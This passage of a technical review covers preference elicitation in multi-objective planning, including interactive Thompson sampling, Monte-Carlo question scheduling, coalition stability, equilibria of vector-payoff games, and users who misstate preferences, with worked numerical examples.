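Roijers and colleagues ran ordinary Thompson sampling with the true utility function as a baseline, to measure how much not knowing the user's preferences reduces performance. All the users were simulated.

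The first test had five options. Three of them had average vectors of (0.4, 0.4), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), and each of the other two was worse than one of these on both objectives. Utility was 6.25 times the product of the two objectives, so (0.4, 0.4) was best, with a utility of 1, while (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) each had about 0.56. No linear planner can find the best option, because for any weights either (0.1, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.1) has a weighted sum of at least 0.5, while (0.4, 0.4) always has 0.4. ITS therefore kept losing utility at a steady rate. With no waiting time between questions, the regret of GUTS stayed close to the baseline's.

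The second test kept the same averages but was set in organic farming, where a farmer wants two species of predatory insect to control two pests. Utility was the smaller of the two insect counts, as it was for the earlier user who judges a plan by its weaker objective. The counts varied much more from trial to trial than the results in the first test, but GUTS still learned and asked fewer questions than ITS.

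The largest tests used 20 random options, two objectives and random cubic utility functions. With no waiting time, GUTS had 5.8% more regret than the baseline after 1,500 trials. Longer waits between questions had the following effect:

| Trials to wait after each question | Extra regret over the baseline after 500 trials | Questions, compared with no waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
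| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

Waiting 20 trials didn't cut the number of questions to a twentieth, because GUTS doesn't query the user at every step even when it can. Roijers and colleagues suspect that each question also became more informative, since the planner had learned more about the options beforehand. Slow replies from the user therefore reduce performance, but the method still works.

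The utilities in these problems ranged from about 1 for the worst option to 5 for the best. Random errors of size 0.1 or 0.5 in the answers made little difference, but errors of size 1.0 could make GUTS unstable. Several wrong answers in a row sometimes led GUTS to rank a poor option as the best, and both the regret and the number of questions suddenly rose. In one such case it recovered before the end of the run. The gap between GUTS and the baseline also widened with four and six objectives, because a utility function over six objectives takes many more answers to learn than one over two.

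These results are only experimental because Gaussian processes make guarantees hard to prove, but there are proofs for related problems. *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* (2017) gives regret bounds for Thompson sampling with three families of preference functions. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Astudillo et al. prove that their version of Thompson sampling, which learns from comparisons, converges to the right answer given enough of them. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) analyses bandits that tailor their choices to a user's preferences. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) studies bandits that serve many users and can ask them questions, though one user's choice doesn't affect another's results.

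### Planning when to ask

GUTS decides at each step whether a question looks useful now, without considering whether it would be more useful later. Timing matters most when both trials and questions are limited. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification...* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) studies that case. The planner has separate budgets for trials and questions, and is judged only on its final recommendation, not on losses along the way.

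Answers show which options deserve more trials, and trials show which comparisons are realistic, so each kind of information improves the other. To see how much this matters, Reymond and colleagues first tried some fixed timetables on 10,000 random problems with simulated users and linear utility:

| When the planner asks | How often it finds the best option |
|---|---|
| After all the trials, with the trials shared equally among the options | 67.0% |
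| After all the trials, with more trials for promising options | 67.8% |
| Before any trials | 72.7% |
| At even intervals during the trials | 75.1% |
| Never, because it knows the true weights | 83.3% |

Asking at the end was barely better than sharing the trials equally. Without any answers, every option on the Pareto front could still be the best, so the planner spread its trials too thinly and never measured the important options well. Asking at the start did better, even though the questions were about made-up value vectors. Real people may find questions about imaginary plans harder to answer than simulated users do, so the advantage of asking first could be smaller for them. Spacing the questions evenly gave the best result of the three timetables on 86% of the problems.

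Their method, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), works out a timetable as it goes. Before each action, it does the following:

1. Draw a possible world from what it currently believes, with a value vector for every option and a set of weights for the user.
2. Play out the rest of both budgets in this world, with the drawn weights supplying the answers.
3. Score the outcome by how sure the planner would be of its final recommendation.
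4. Repeat this many times, then take the action with the best average score, which is either a trial of one particular option or a question.

When it does ask, it draws one utility function and one set of value vectors, and shows the user the two highest-ranked options. It applies Boutilier's idea of treating questioning as a planning problem, but uses simulation instead of hours of advance computation. It can account for the value of a question that becomes useful only after several more steps.

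On 30 random problems with two objectives, MCBUL found the best option 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the same number of questions were asked at even intervals and 85.3% for a planner that already knew the user's weights. MCBUL did better than even intervals on all 30 problems. Better timing therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between asking at even intervals and knowing the weights.

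That took 100,000 simulated runs for each decision. Reymond and colleagues also tried a simpler score: 1 if the planner ended up recommending the drawn user's best option and 0 otherwise. It took about a tenth as much work to compute but needed about ten times as many runs to do as well, and it beat asking at even intervals on only 73% of the problems.

MCBUL has trouble with many options because each one adds a branch to every step of the simulation. Its representation of the user's weights also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Both problems are serious for a team of agents. If each joint plan counts as one option, the twenty commuters in the opening example have over a million options.

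### Hard and soft pruning

The older methods drew a line through the possible weights after each answer and threw away everything on the wrong side. This is hard pruning. MCBUL uses soft pruning, which makes the weights on the wrong side less likely but keeps them. It represents the user by 100 possible sets of weights, and after each answer it multiplies the probability of each set by

$$\begin{cases} 1-\eta & \text{if the weights agree with the answer} \\ \eta & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

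and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here η is the assumed rate of wrong answers, which Reymond and colleagues set to 5%.

Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the user says that (6, 6) is better than (10, 0). The first plan has a utility of 6 whatever *w* is, and the second has 3, 5 or 7, so only *w* = 0.7 disagrees with the answer. If the user then faces the same comparison twice more and picks (10, 0) both times, the probabilities change like this:

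| | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After "(6, 6)", with η = 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| After one "(10, 0)" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After another "(10, 0)" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| After "(6, 6)", with η = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With an error rate of zero, the first answer permanently excludes 0.7, even if that answer was a mistake. A later answer of "(10, 0)" would expose the mistake by contradicting every remaining weight. After this hard pruning, though, the planner would probably not ask again, because (10, 0) is worse than (6, 6) for all the weights that remain.

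A fixed error rate is still crude, because it treats a near-tie and an obvious choice as equally easy to get wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with σ = 1, the answer "(6, 6)" would change the three probabilities to 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. The weight 0.7 keeps more of its probability than under a fixed error rate, because a user with that weight only slightly prefers (10, 0) and could easily misjudge it. GUTS also accounts for close choices being easier to misjudge, with a slightly different formula.

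Soft pruning leaves every plan a small chance of being the best, so the planner can't save time as branch-and-bound search normally does, by permanently abandoning partial plans. One compromise is to stop working on plans whose chance falls below some threshold but keep enough of a record to return to them. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would take more memory and repeat some work.

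### Errors that answers can't correct

Even a user who never makes a mistake can't tell the planner how well a plan works, so the planner has to estimate this from trials. The closer the plans are in utility, the more accurate the estimates have to be. *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* uses a "preference radius" to measure how far the estimates can be off before the preferred option changes. For a user with *w* = 0.55, plan B has a utility of 6 and plan A has 5.5, so B stays ahead as long as every estimate is less than 0.25 from the true value. For a user with *w* = 0.59, A's utility rises to 5.9, and the estimates have to be within 0.05. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, as they usually do, the planner needs about 25 times as many trials for the second user, although choosing the wrong plan would lose that user only a fifth as much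 utility.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *IMO3*, separate the two sources of error. They consider a company that wants to change the policy behind an online service. Testing a new policy on live customers takes weeks, so the computer estimates its value vector from records of the current policy. If the current policy took some action 10% of the time in a given situation and the new one would take it 50% of the time, each recorded result of that action counts five times. The computer shows the designer a series of estimated value vectors and asks whether each one is acceptable. For linear utility, they prove that with high probability the final policy loses at most

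$$L\,e^{-aT} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N}}$$

compared with the best one. *T* is the number of answers, *N* is the number of records, *L* is the number of policies the computer may ask about, and *a* and *b* depend on the problem. The first term shrinks very fast as the designer answers more questions. The second doesn't depend on the answers at all, and halving it takes four times as many records. Past a certain point, then, more questions only give a more exact picture of what the designer thinks about inaccurate numbers.

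Wang and colleagues also tried more complex versions that adapted the questions to the answers. None did better than choosing the mix of questions in advance, which seems to conflict with the results for MCBUL. One likely reason is that the records were fixed, so an early answer couldn't help the planner decide what to try next, as it can in a bandit.

### From single choices to whole plans

Most planners have to construct their options, whereas a bandit has them from the start. In their Amsterdam traffic study, Zintgraf and colleagues finished all the simulations before asking experts about their preferences. They modelled the experts' utility with a Gaussian process, as GUTS does, and their experiments with simulated users show how to learn more from each answer.

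One improvement was to start from a rough guess that all objectives matter equally and that utility is linear. This helped at first but later hindered the model, so the computer drops the guess after five questions. Another was to add comparisons with an obvious answer. Every real plan is at least as good as an imaginary one with the worst value on every objective, and no better than one with the best value on every objective. The computer can add these answers without asking the user, and they teach the model that higher values are better.

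These tests also suggest why ranking worked better than comparisons for simulated users. In the comparisons, the winner of each round is compared with a new plan. If one plan beats four others in a row, the results show that it is the best of the five, but not how the other four rank. In a ranking, the user inserts each new plan into an ordered list, which also gives the computer information about the weaker plans and helps it choose better which plan to show next.

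The two traffic experts ended up with the same signal setting when they ranked settings, but with different ones when they compared pairs. So at least one of them was satisfied with two different settings, depending on the type of question. Satisfaction doesn't show that a user has found the best plan, but it may be the only result a study can observe with real users. The software also treated the simulator's averages as exact.

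### Asking where the planner is unsure

In *Preference-Guided Planning*, Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018) describe a planner that asks an expert questions while it builds the plan. It breaks a task into smaller ones until it reaches simple actions. To build a house, for example, the planner first splits the task into laying the foundation, putting up the walls and adding the roof. At most points there are several ways to continue. The planner tries each one for a few steps, scores it by the length of the plan so far and the distance still to go, and turns the scores into probabilities. If no option stands out, it asks the expert.

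The expert replies with a rule, such as "if there is space on the table, put the block there instead of stacking it", which the planner can reuse wherever its conditions hold. Each rule adds a point to the options it favours and subtracts one from those it advises against. If two options were equally likely, one such rule changes the odds to about 88–12. This is soft pruning again, since the planner still tries the other option if the favoured one fails.

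In tests on 12 kinds of problem, including card games, logistics and stacking blocks, the planner had ten minutes per problem. It solved more problems than planners that got no advice, asked for it at random moments or got it all at the start, and its plans were shorter on average. Advice it asked for changed its decision in 87% of the cases where the advice applied, compared with 77% for advice given in advance. The difference almost vanished on two kinds of problem. In familiar puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, good rules were easy to think of beforehand.

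The experimenters also played the expert, so they knew how the planner worked and what would help it. The rules were advice on how to find short plans quickly and didn't express what anybody wanted from the result. The experiments are decent evidence that a planner can recognise when help is useful, but not that it can learn a utility function this way.

Das and colleagues also argue for asking early. If an answer reduces the planner's errors by the same amount whenever it comes, each step of delay adds the same loss. That condition doesn't hold when the planner's estimates improve over time, because the planner can ask a better question later.

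### How many questions are enough

When utility is linear and the environment is known, a planner needs only a limited number of questions. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a user compares two policies correctly if the policies' utilities differ by more than ε, and otherwise reports being unable to tell them apart. Its method looks for the points where the user can't tell the difference.

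With the three plans from before, it starts with the plans that are best on a single objective, A and C, and asks which is better. It then offers the loser against a chance of getting the winner, with nothing otherwise, and adjusts the chance. For a user with *w* = 0.55 and ε = 0.1, the questions could go like this:

| Question | Utilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 5.5 and 4.5 | A |
| C, or a 50% chance of A? | 4.5 and 2.75 | C |
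| C, or a 75% chance of A? | 4.5 and 4.13 | C |
| C, or an 87.5% chance of A? | 4.5 and 4.81 | the chance of A |
| C, or an 81.25% chance of A? | 4.5 and 4.47 | can't tell |

C is therefore worth about 0.8125 times as much as A, so 10(1 − *w*) ≈ 0.8125 × 10*w* and *w* ≈ 0.552. B is the best plan for that weight, and the planner found this without asking about B.

With *k* objectives, the method repeats the search for each further policy, up to *k* policies whose value vectors point in different directions, and then solves a set of linear equations for the weights. The number of questions is at most proportional to *k* log(*k*/ε), so halving ε adds about one question per objective. The guarantee on the result is weaker, since the utility lost can be proportional to the cube root of ε, and halving the loss then requires the user to be eight times as discerning. Shao and colleagues don't know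 whether this guarantee is the best possible.

They also consider how to show a policy to a person, since a list of actions for thousands of situations would mean little. Their solution is to show at most *k* + 1 possible courses of events, each with a probability, whose average exactly matches the policy's value vector. A random sample would be inadequate because it could easily leave out a rare crash.

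One example is a trip to the airport that takes 40 minutes by road 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The road is faster on average, at 54 minutes, and the method assumes that the user decides by the average. But somebody with a plane to catch would probably choose the subway, and the method would then misestimate how much this person cares about time. Showing users the risks makes the question easier to understand, but it also makes them more likely to judge single results (ESR) when the planner assumes they judge averages (SER).

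When the environment is unknown, Shao and colleagues suggest estimating it first and applying the method to the estimate. This keeps the number of questions small but does not remove the errors in the estimate.

### Steering a learning system

In the hardest case, the system has to learn its policies by trial and error over many steps, and the user sees them half-finished. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapts a method that trains a whole population of neural networks, each with its own trade-off between two objectives. After every round of training, the user picks a favourite from the undominated policies found so far. If the favourite scores *z* on an objective, further training is limited to policies that score at least

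$$z - \delta\sqrt{|z|}$$

on that objective, and the same goes for the other one. The second term leaves a small margin, set by δ, for policies that are slightly worse now but may improve.

Zeng tested this on two standard simulations, a car that has to get up a hill and a running robot. The simulated user had a target in mind and always picked the policy closest to it. The table shows how many of five runs reached the target within the time limit:

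| Task and target | With a user's choices | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Car: balance of time and fuel | 5 | 5 |
| Car: mostly a fast arrival | 5 | 0 |
| Car: mostly low fuel use | 5 | 3 |
| Robot: balance of speed and effort | 3 | 5 |
| Robot: mostly speed | 1 | 4 |
| Robot: mostly low effort | 5 | 1 |

The choices helped most when the user wanted a lopsided trade-off, since ordinary training spreads its effort over all the trade-offs. They made results worse on two of the robot's three targets. The search got stuck because the limits excluded policies that looked poor at the time but could have led to better ones. In another test with the robot, the limits excluded every policy at one point. Lust's search for short tours had a similar weakness, because dropping plans early left it fewer to build on.

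This is hard pruning applied before the policies are fully learned. The user's choice may be accurate about the policies shown, but the system treats it as a judgement on what every other policy could become. Zeng suggests loosening the limits when progress stalls. The simulated user worsened the problem by repeatedly picking the same policy, whereas a person who saw no progress might have tried another.

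## Separate utility functions: coalitions and equilibria (2017 to 2021)

When agents share one utility function, their candidate set contains every plan that could still be best. When each agent serves a different user, a plan that is best for some users can still fail because another user's agent would rather do something else. A candidate must therefore also be stable, meaning that no agent wants to leave it and, where agents can leave in groups, no group wants to either.

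A planner that doesn't know the agents' utility functions can keep every plan that would be stable for some combination of the functions still possible, much like the list of possible winners in a vote. If a single answer then shows that one agent would leave under a plan, the planner can remove that plan even if every other agent likes it.

Coverage sets still have some uses here. The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues suggests that agents who get the same value vector could agree by contract to carry out only plans from a coverage set, then negotiate over which one. An agent could also keep a coverage set of its own best responses to the others, but it would need a separate set for each combination of things they might do.

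### Dividing people into teams

Igarashi and Roijers (2017), in *Multi-criteria Coalition Formation Games*, study how to divide agents into teams, or coalitions. For example, a manager might use the productivity, creativity and number of conflicts of earlier teams to predict how any new team would do on these criteria. The predictions are public, and everybody in a team gets the same value vector. Only the users' weights on the criteria are private. The users in this example are employees, who may be unable to state their weights and could find it awkward to rank possible teammates openly.

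Igarashi and Roijers assume that utility is linear and that the planner can ask a user which of two teams is better. The planner looks for a division into teams that is individually stable. Write **q**(*S*) for the value vector of team *S* and *u*<sub>i</sub> for the utility function of agent *i*'s user. Agent *i* can move from team *C* to team *S* if

$$u_i(\mathbf{q}(S \cup \{i\})) > u_i(\mathbf{q}(C)) \quad\text{and}\quad u_j(\mathbf{q}(S \cup \{i\})) \ge u_j(\mathbf{q}(S)) \;\text{ for every } j \in S$$

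A division of agents into teams is individually stable if no agent can move to a team it prefers without making someone in that team worse off. Leaving to work alone also counts as a move.

Nash stability is stricter because it drops the second condition and lets an agent join any team without that team's consent. Core stability requires that no group of agents would all be better off forming a new team together. Igarashi and Roijers didn't search for core-stable divisions, because checking a division for core stability means going through every possible group.

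Their algorithm, local stability search, works like this:

1. Put every agent in a team of its own.
2. Look for a move that must be an improvement whatever the weights are, because the enlarged team beats both the agent's old team and the team it joins on the Pareto test. Make that move without asking anybody.
3. If there is no such move, take the agents in random order and consider each team they could join. If the answers so far don't show whether an agent's user would prefer the new team, ask that user.
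4. If the agent wants to move, check the members of the new team in the same way. Stop at the first one who objects.
5. If nobody objects, make the move and go back to step 2. Stop when no moves are left or time runs out.

Each answer adds a linear constraint on one user's weights, as in the methods for a single decision maker. Two small linear programs then show whether a later question is necessary.

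### A search with three researchers

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy can work alone or together, and the public scores for each possible team are as follows (this example is not from the paper):

| Team | Impact | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 2 | 2 |
| Bo alone | 2 | 2 |
| Cy alone | 1 | 6 |
| Ann and Bo | 3 | 3 |
| Ann and Cy | 5 | 2 |
| Bo and Cy | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The search starts with everybody alone. Ann and Bo each do better together on both criteria, so they form a team without answering any questions. After that, no move is certain to be an improvement.

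Next, the planner considers moving Ann to Cy. Ann would gain if Ann's weight on impact is above 1/3, so the planner asks Ann to choose between (5, 2) and (3, 3). Say Ann picks (5, 2). The planner then asks Cy to compare (5, 2) with working alone at (1, 6), and Cy prefers to work alone. Ann therefore stays with Bo, and the planner has learned that Cy's weight on impact is below 1/2.

The planner then asks Bo to compare (2, 5) with (3, 3). Suppose Bo would also rather work with Cy. The planner doesn't need to ask Cy this time, because anyone with a weight below 1/2 prefers (1, 6) to (2, 5). For the same reason, Cy won't want to join Ann and Bo at (4, 1). No moves are left, so the search stops after three questions. The division is individually stable but not Nash stable, since Ann and Bo would each leave if they didn't need Cy's consent.

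Cy's answer alone would have been enough. It rules out every division in which Cy has a partner, because Cy would leave to work alone. Ann and Bo are certain to team up if Cy works alone, so only one stable division remains. The search queried Ann and Bo first because it checks whether an agent wants to move before checking whether the new team would object. A method that selected the most informative question could have started with Cy.

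### When no division is stable

Igarashi and Roijers give an example in which the search can never succeed. It has three researchers and three criteria:

| Team | Productivity | Creativity | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher working alone scores 0 on everything, and a team of all three scores −1 on everything. Researcher 1 cares only about productivity, researcher 2 only about creativity and researcher 3 only about timeliness.

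If agents 1 and 2 work together, 2 can gain by leaving to join 3, who is alone and would prefer a partner. But then 3 can gain by leaving for 1, and after that 1 can gain by leaving for 2, which restores the original division. If all three are alone, any two will team up, and if all three are together, each will leave. None of the five possible divisions is stable, even though the planner knows every agent's preferences exactly.

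The users don't have to disagree this much. Igarashi and Roijers prove that, however close together the users' weights are required to be, some game with two criteria and at least three agents has no division that is individually stable or core stable. Here is a case built by their method, where researcher 1 puts a weight of 0.61 on the first criterion and the other two put 0.51 on it:

| Team | Value vector | Utility for 1 | Utility for 2 | Utility for 3 |
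|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | 0.610 | 0.510 | |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 0.05) | | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 1.1) | 0.429 | | 0.539 |

The preferences form the same circle as before, so near-agreement doesn't guarantee a stable division. However, researcher 3 gains less than 1% by leaving 2 for 1, so a small penalty for switching would keep the team of 2 and 3 together. A user might also get such a close comparison wrong.

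If all the users have the same utility function, there is always a division that is both individually stable and core stable. It can be found by first forming the team with the highest utility, choosing one that can't grow without getting worse. Nobody in it wants to leave, and its members won't admit anybody else. Repeating this with the remaining agents completes the division. Igarashi and Roijers also prove that in this case agents who keep making permitted moves always reach an individually stable division, wherever they start.

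Rădulescu and colleagues argue in the survey that choosing teams is about the simplest case of agents agreeing on a shared value vector. They conclude that if even that can lack a stable outcome, agents that pursue only their own users' utility could negotiate a contract forever.

### How many comparisons the search needed

Such circles were rare in the experiments. In one set of tests, with random scores for every possible team and random weights for every user, the search found an individually stable division in all but 2 of 800 problems. It found Nash-stable divisions less often, and that success rate fell as the number of agents grew.

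The other tests simulated researchers choosing co-authors. A team's score on each criterion was the sum of its members' scores minus a penalty that doubled with each extra member, which kept teams small. The search found both kinds of stable division every time.

Igarashi and Roijers compared it with a version that didn't use earlier answers to work out new ones, and asked whenever the Pareto test couldn't settle a comparison. The table shows the average number of questions per agent with two criteria:

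| Test | Local stability search | Without using earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores, 40 agents, individual stability | 3.3 | 18.7 |
| Co-authors, 80 agents, individual stability | 3.7 | 40 |
| Co-authors, 80 agents, Nash stability | about the same | 154 |

Three or four comparisons per person seem manageable. In the random tests, each additional agent raised the number of questions per agent by only 0.017, while each additional criterion raised it by about 3. With 20 co-authors and nine criteria, the search needed 10.6 questions per agent for individual stability and 14.4 for Nash stability.

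These figures make sense if most of the questions go into learning each user's weights. With two criteria, one number describes a user's preferences, and a few answers determine it closely enough to predict most later ones. But four questions per user, each halving the range, would narrow every user's weight to 1/16 of its original range before the search began. Igarashi and Roijers didn't test that approach. Their results show that the planner should remember what users have said, but they are weak evidence that asking during the search takes fewer questions than asking beforehand, or that one user's answers often make it unnecessary to ask another.

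The users were simulated, always told the truth and never made mistakes. If it runs out of time, the search can't establish whether a stable division exists. The survey adds that nobody knows how well the approach would work with non-linear utility, or in a system that is still learning. While a system is learning, a team could break up because the estimate of its results changed, even though its members' preferences hadn't.

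### Questions for two commuters

The commuters from the opening section don't need anybody's consent to take a taxi or a train, so the standard for them is a Nash equilibrium. A commuter whose weight on cost, *w*, is below 4/7 always prefers a taxi, one above 0.8 always prefers the train, and one in between wants a taxi only if the other shares it. The equilibria without randomising are:

| | Y below 4/7 | Y between 4/7 and 0.8 | Y above 0.8 |
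|---|---|---|---|
| X below 4/7 | both taxi | both taxi | X taxi, Y train |
| X between 4/7 and 0.8 | both taxi | both taxi, or both train | both train |
| X above 0.8 | X train, Y taxi | both train | both train |

The planner can start by asking Y whether a lone taxi is better than the train. If Y says yes, Y will take a taxi whatever X does, since sharing only makes it cheaper. X then has to choose between a shared taxi and the train, so the planner can determine the outcome by asking X which is better, without learning either agent's weight exactly. Comparing a lone taxi with the train was a poor question when a single employer judged the result, but it is useful here because the answer can make Y's action predictable.

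If Y prefers the train to taking a taxi alone, the planner can ask X the same question. If X prefers the taxi, X will take it, and the planner can determine the outcome by asking Y one more question. If X also prefers the train, both taking the train is an equilibrium, because neither would switch to a taxi alone.

If any stable plan will do, the planner can stop there, after two questions. But if both weights are below 0.8, sharing a taxi is also an equilibrium, and both users prefer it. Checking this takes up to two more questions. Local stability search has the same weakness, since it stops at the first stable division it finds without checking for a better one.

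When both weights are between 4/7 and 0.8, more questions about weights can't choose between the two equilibria. What each agent should do depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the other commuter takes a taxi, a taxi is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{35w - 20}{10w}$$

For a user with *w* = 0.7, the agent has to be at least 64% sure that the other will share, and with *w* = 0.78, 94% sure. Knowing the weights therefore shows how much trust a shared taxi requires, but creating that trust takes something else, such as a binding agreement.

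According to the survey, a binding agreement can also cover unstable plans, which may be better for everybody than the stable ones. The survey also describes the risk that, in repeated dealings, an agent might deliberately disrupt a stable plan to strengthen its position the next time the agents choose a plan.

### A game with no equilibrium

The commuters always have at least one equilibrium because their utility is linear. To prove that this guarantee can fail when users judge average results (SER), Rădulescu and colleagues gave an example in 2020 in which two agents each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same value vector:

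| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1: middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Agent 1: right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

If the vector is (*x*, *y*), agent 1's user has utility *x*² + *y*² and agent 2's user has utility *xy*. Both functions fit the rule that more is never worse. Agent 1's user prefers lopsided results, with a utility of 16 for (4, 0) and 8 for (2, 2). Agent 2's user prefers balanced results, with a utility of 0 for (4, 0) and 4 for (2, 2).

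The two numbers in each vector add up to 4, so every result has the form (2 + *d*, 2 − *d*), where *d* measures the imbalance. Each agent adds 1 to *d* by choosing left, subtracts 1 by choosing right and leaves it unchanged by choosing middle. If the agents randomise, the average imbalance is *d* = *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are their average contributions and can be anything from −1 to 1. The utilities of the average result are

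$$u_1 = 8 + 2d^2, \qquad u_2 = 4 - d^2$$

Agent 2 wants *d* to be 0 and can always achieve this by choosing *b* = −*a*. Agent 1 wants *d* to be as far from 0 as possible. It chooses left if *b* is zero or positive and right if *b* is negative, so *d* ends up at least 1 away from 0. There is no equilibrium, because in an equilibrium both agents would be doing the best they can, and *d* would have to be both 0 and at least 1 away from 0.

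If the same users judge single results (ESR), there is an equilibrium in which agent 2 always chooses middle and agent 1 chooses left or right with equal probability. Every result is then (3, 1) or (1, 3), which gives agent 1's user a utility of 10 and agent 2's user a utility of 3, and neither agent can do better alone. Under SER, the users judge the average result, (2, 2), which is worth only 8 to agent 1's user, so agent 1 would switch to choosing left every time.

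Agent 1's dislike of averages causes the problem. When agent 2 chooses middle, always playing left and always playing right are equally good for agent 1, but mixing them evenly is the worst thing it can do. The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists require a mixture of two best responses to be a best response too. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* investigates which restrictions on the utility functions would restore this guarantee. It also shows that a game can have different numbers of equilibria under SER and ESR, with none in common, and defines equilibria for games in which some users judge averages and others judge single results.

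Asking about preferences can't help in this game, because the planner already knows both utility functions. It could settle for a plan that neither agent gains much by leaving, but even under the best such plan, either agent could gain about 0.67 by leaving. That is a lot for agent 2's user, whose utility would be about 3.3. In simulations by Rădulescu and colleagues, agents that learned over 10,000 rounds kept cycling among a few pairs of actions.

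### Recommendations from outside

Rădulescu and colleagues also gave each agent a private recommendation before every round. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. They always recommended middle to agent 2. For agent 1, they recommended left 75% of the time and right 25% of the time. The agents kept following the recommendations when the users judged the average result for each recommendation separately, but drifted away from them when the users judged the average over all the recommendations.

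The definition behind the first result is a little too lenient because it compares each recommendation only with switching to a single other action. If agent 2 follows the recommendation, the average result is (2.5, 1.5), with a utility of 3.75. Always choosing right would also give 3.75. But choosing middle and right half the time each would give an average of (2, 2) and a utility of 4, so agent 2 has a reason to ignore the recommendation.

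Recommending left to agent 1 half the time and right the other half solves this problem. Agent 2 then expects an average of (2, 2), the best possible result for its user, and agent 1 gets a utility of 10 from either recommendation. So recommendations can stabilise a game that has no Nash equilibrium, as Rădulescu and colleagues say, but only if agent 2 doesn't find out which recommendation agent 1 received.

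With linear utility, a planner can ask an agent's user about one alternative action at a time to test whether the agent would leave a plan. With non-linear utility under SER, the user may reject each alternative on its own but still prefer a mixture of them, so the planner also has to ask about average returns.

### What the 2019 survey left open

Agents can also tell each other what they prefer. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (2021) studies this under SER, because under ESR a game with known utility functions reduces to an ordinary one. This communication is between agents, and a planner that has to ask the users themselves faces a further problem.

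Rădulescu and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019 and found two kinds of work that involved asking about preferences during planning or learning. In one kind, such as Interactive Thompson Sampling, the questions concerned a single team utility. In the other, Igarashi and Roijers asked about separate utility functions, but only to check whether agents wanted to leave their current teams. Neither kind combined the questions with negotiation.

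They also saw that methods for a single user can't just be repeated for each user in a group. A single user has no reason to mislead a planner that works only for them, but users with conflicting interests may do better by hiding what they want. In the commuter game, if X has *w* = 0.75 and Y has *w* = 0.85, the only equilibrium is for both to take the train, although X would rather share a taxi. X would gain nothing by falsely claiming to take a taxi whatever happens, because Y prefers the train even to a shared taxi. If Y's weight were also 0.75, the same lie could lead Y to share, and both would be better off. Other lies help one user at another's expense.

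The survey therefore raises the question of whether anyone can design rules that make it worthwhile for users to reveal their true preferences over value vectors and, if not, whether a system could infer their utility functions from their agents' behavior alone.

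## When an agent gains by hiding or misstating its preferences (2002 to 2026)

Most of the methods so far allow for users who make mistakes but not for users who lie. To see how one commuter's lie can cost the other, suppose X has a weight of 0.4 on cost and Y has 0.82, and a planner chooses the plan with the lowest total disutility (utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better):

| Plan | X | Y | True total | Total if Y claims *w* = 1 |
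|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share a taxi | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| X takes a taxi, Y the train | 14 | 9.5 | 23.5 | 19 |
| X takes the train, Y a taxi | 20 | 18.2 | 38.2 | 40 |
| Both take the train | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 25 |

If both are honest, the planner puts them in a shared taxi, although Y would slightly rather take the train. If Y answers as though only cost mattered, the train appears better for Y than sharing by 5 instead of 0.5, and the planner sends Y by train. Y gains 0.5, X loses 4 by paying for a whole taxi, and the true total rises to 23.5. Any claim above 0.96 has the same effect.

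Y can't do this if the planner asks only about the real options. Everybody with a weight above 0.8 ranks the train first, then a shared taxi, then a lone taxi, so a user with 0.82 and a user with 1 give the same answers. To tell them apart, the planner has to ask about a value vector that isn't on offer. It could ask for the highest train fare at which Y would still choose the train over sharing. The honest answer is about 5.6, and any answer above about 9.17 makes the lie work. A gamble between real options would also separate the two users, because its average result is a vector that no single option has.

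Suppose the planner has X's weight and skips the hypothetical question, so its only information about Y is that Y's weight is above 0.8. Sharing then has a maximum regret of 1, and sending Y by train has a maximum regret of 4, so a cautious planner chooses sharing. Without asking how strongly Y feels, the planner has a regret of at most 1, and Y has nothing to exaggerate. Users can still lie about which of two real options is better, but questions about strength of preference give them many more ways to lie.

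### Charging users for their effect on others

The standard remedy is Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. Each user pays for the harm that their preferences do to everybody else:

$$\text{payment}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} c_j(a^*) \;-\; \min_{a} \sum_{j \ne i} c_j(a)$$

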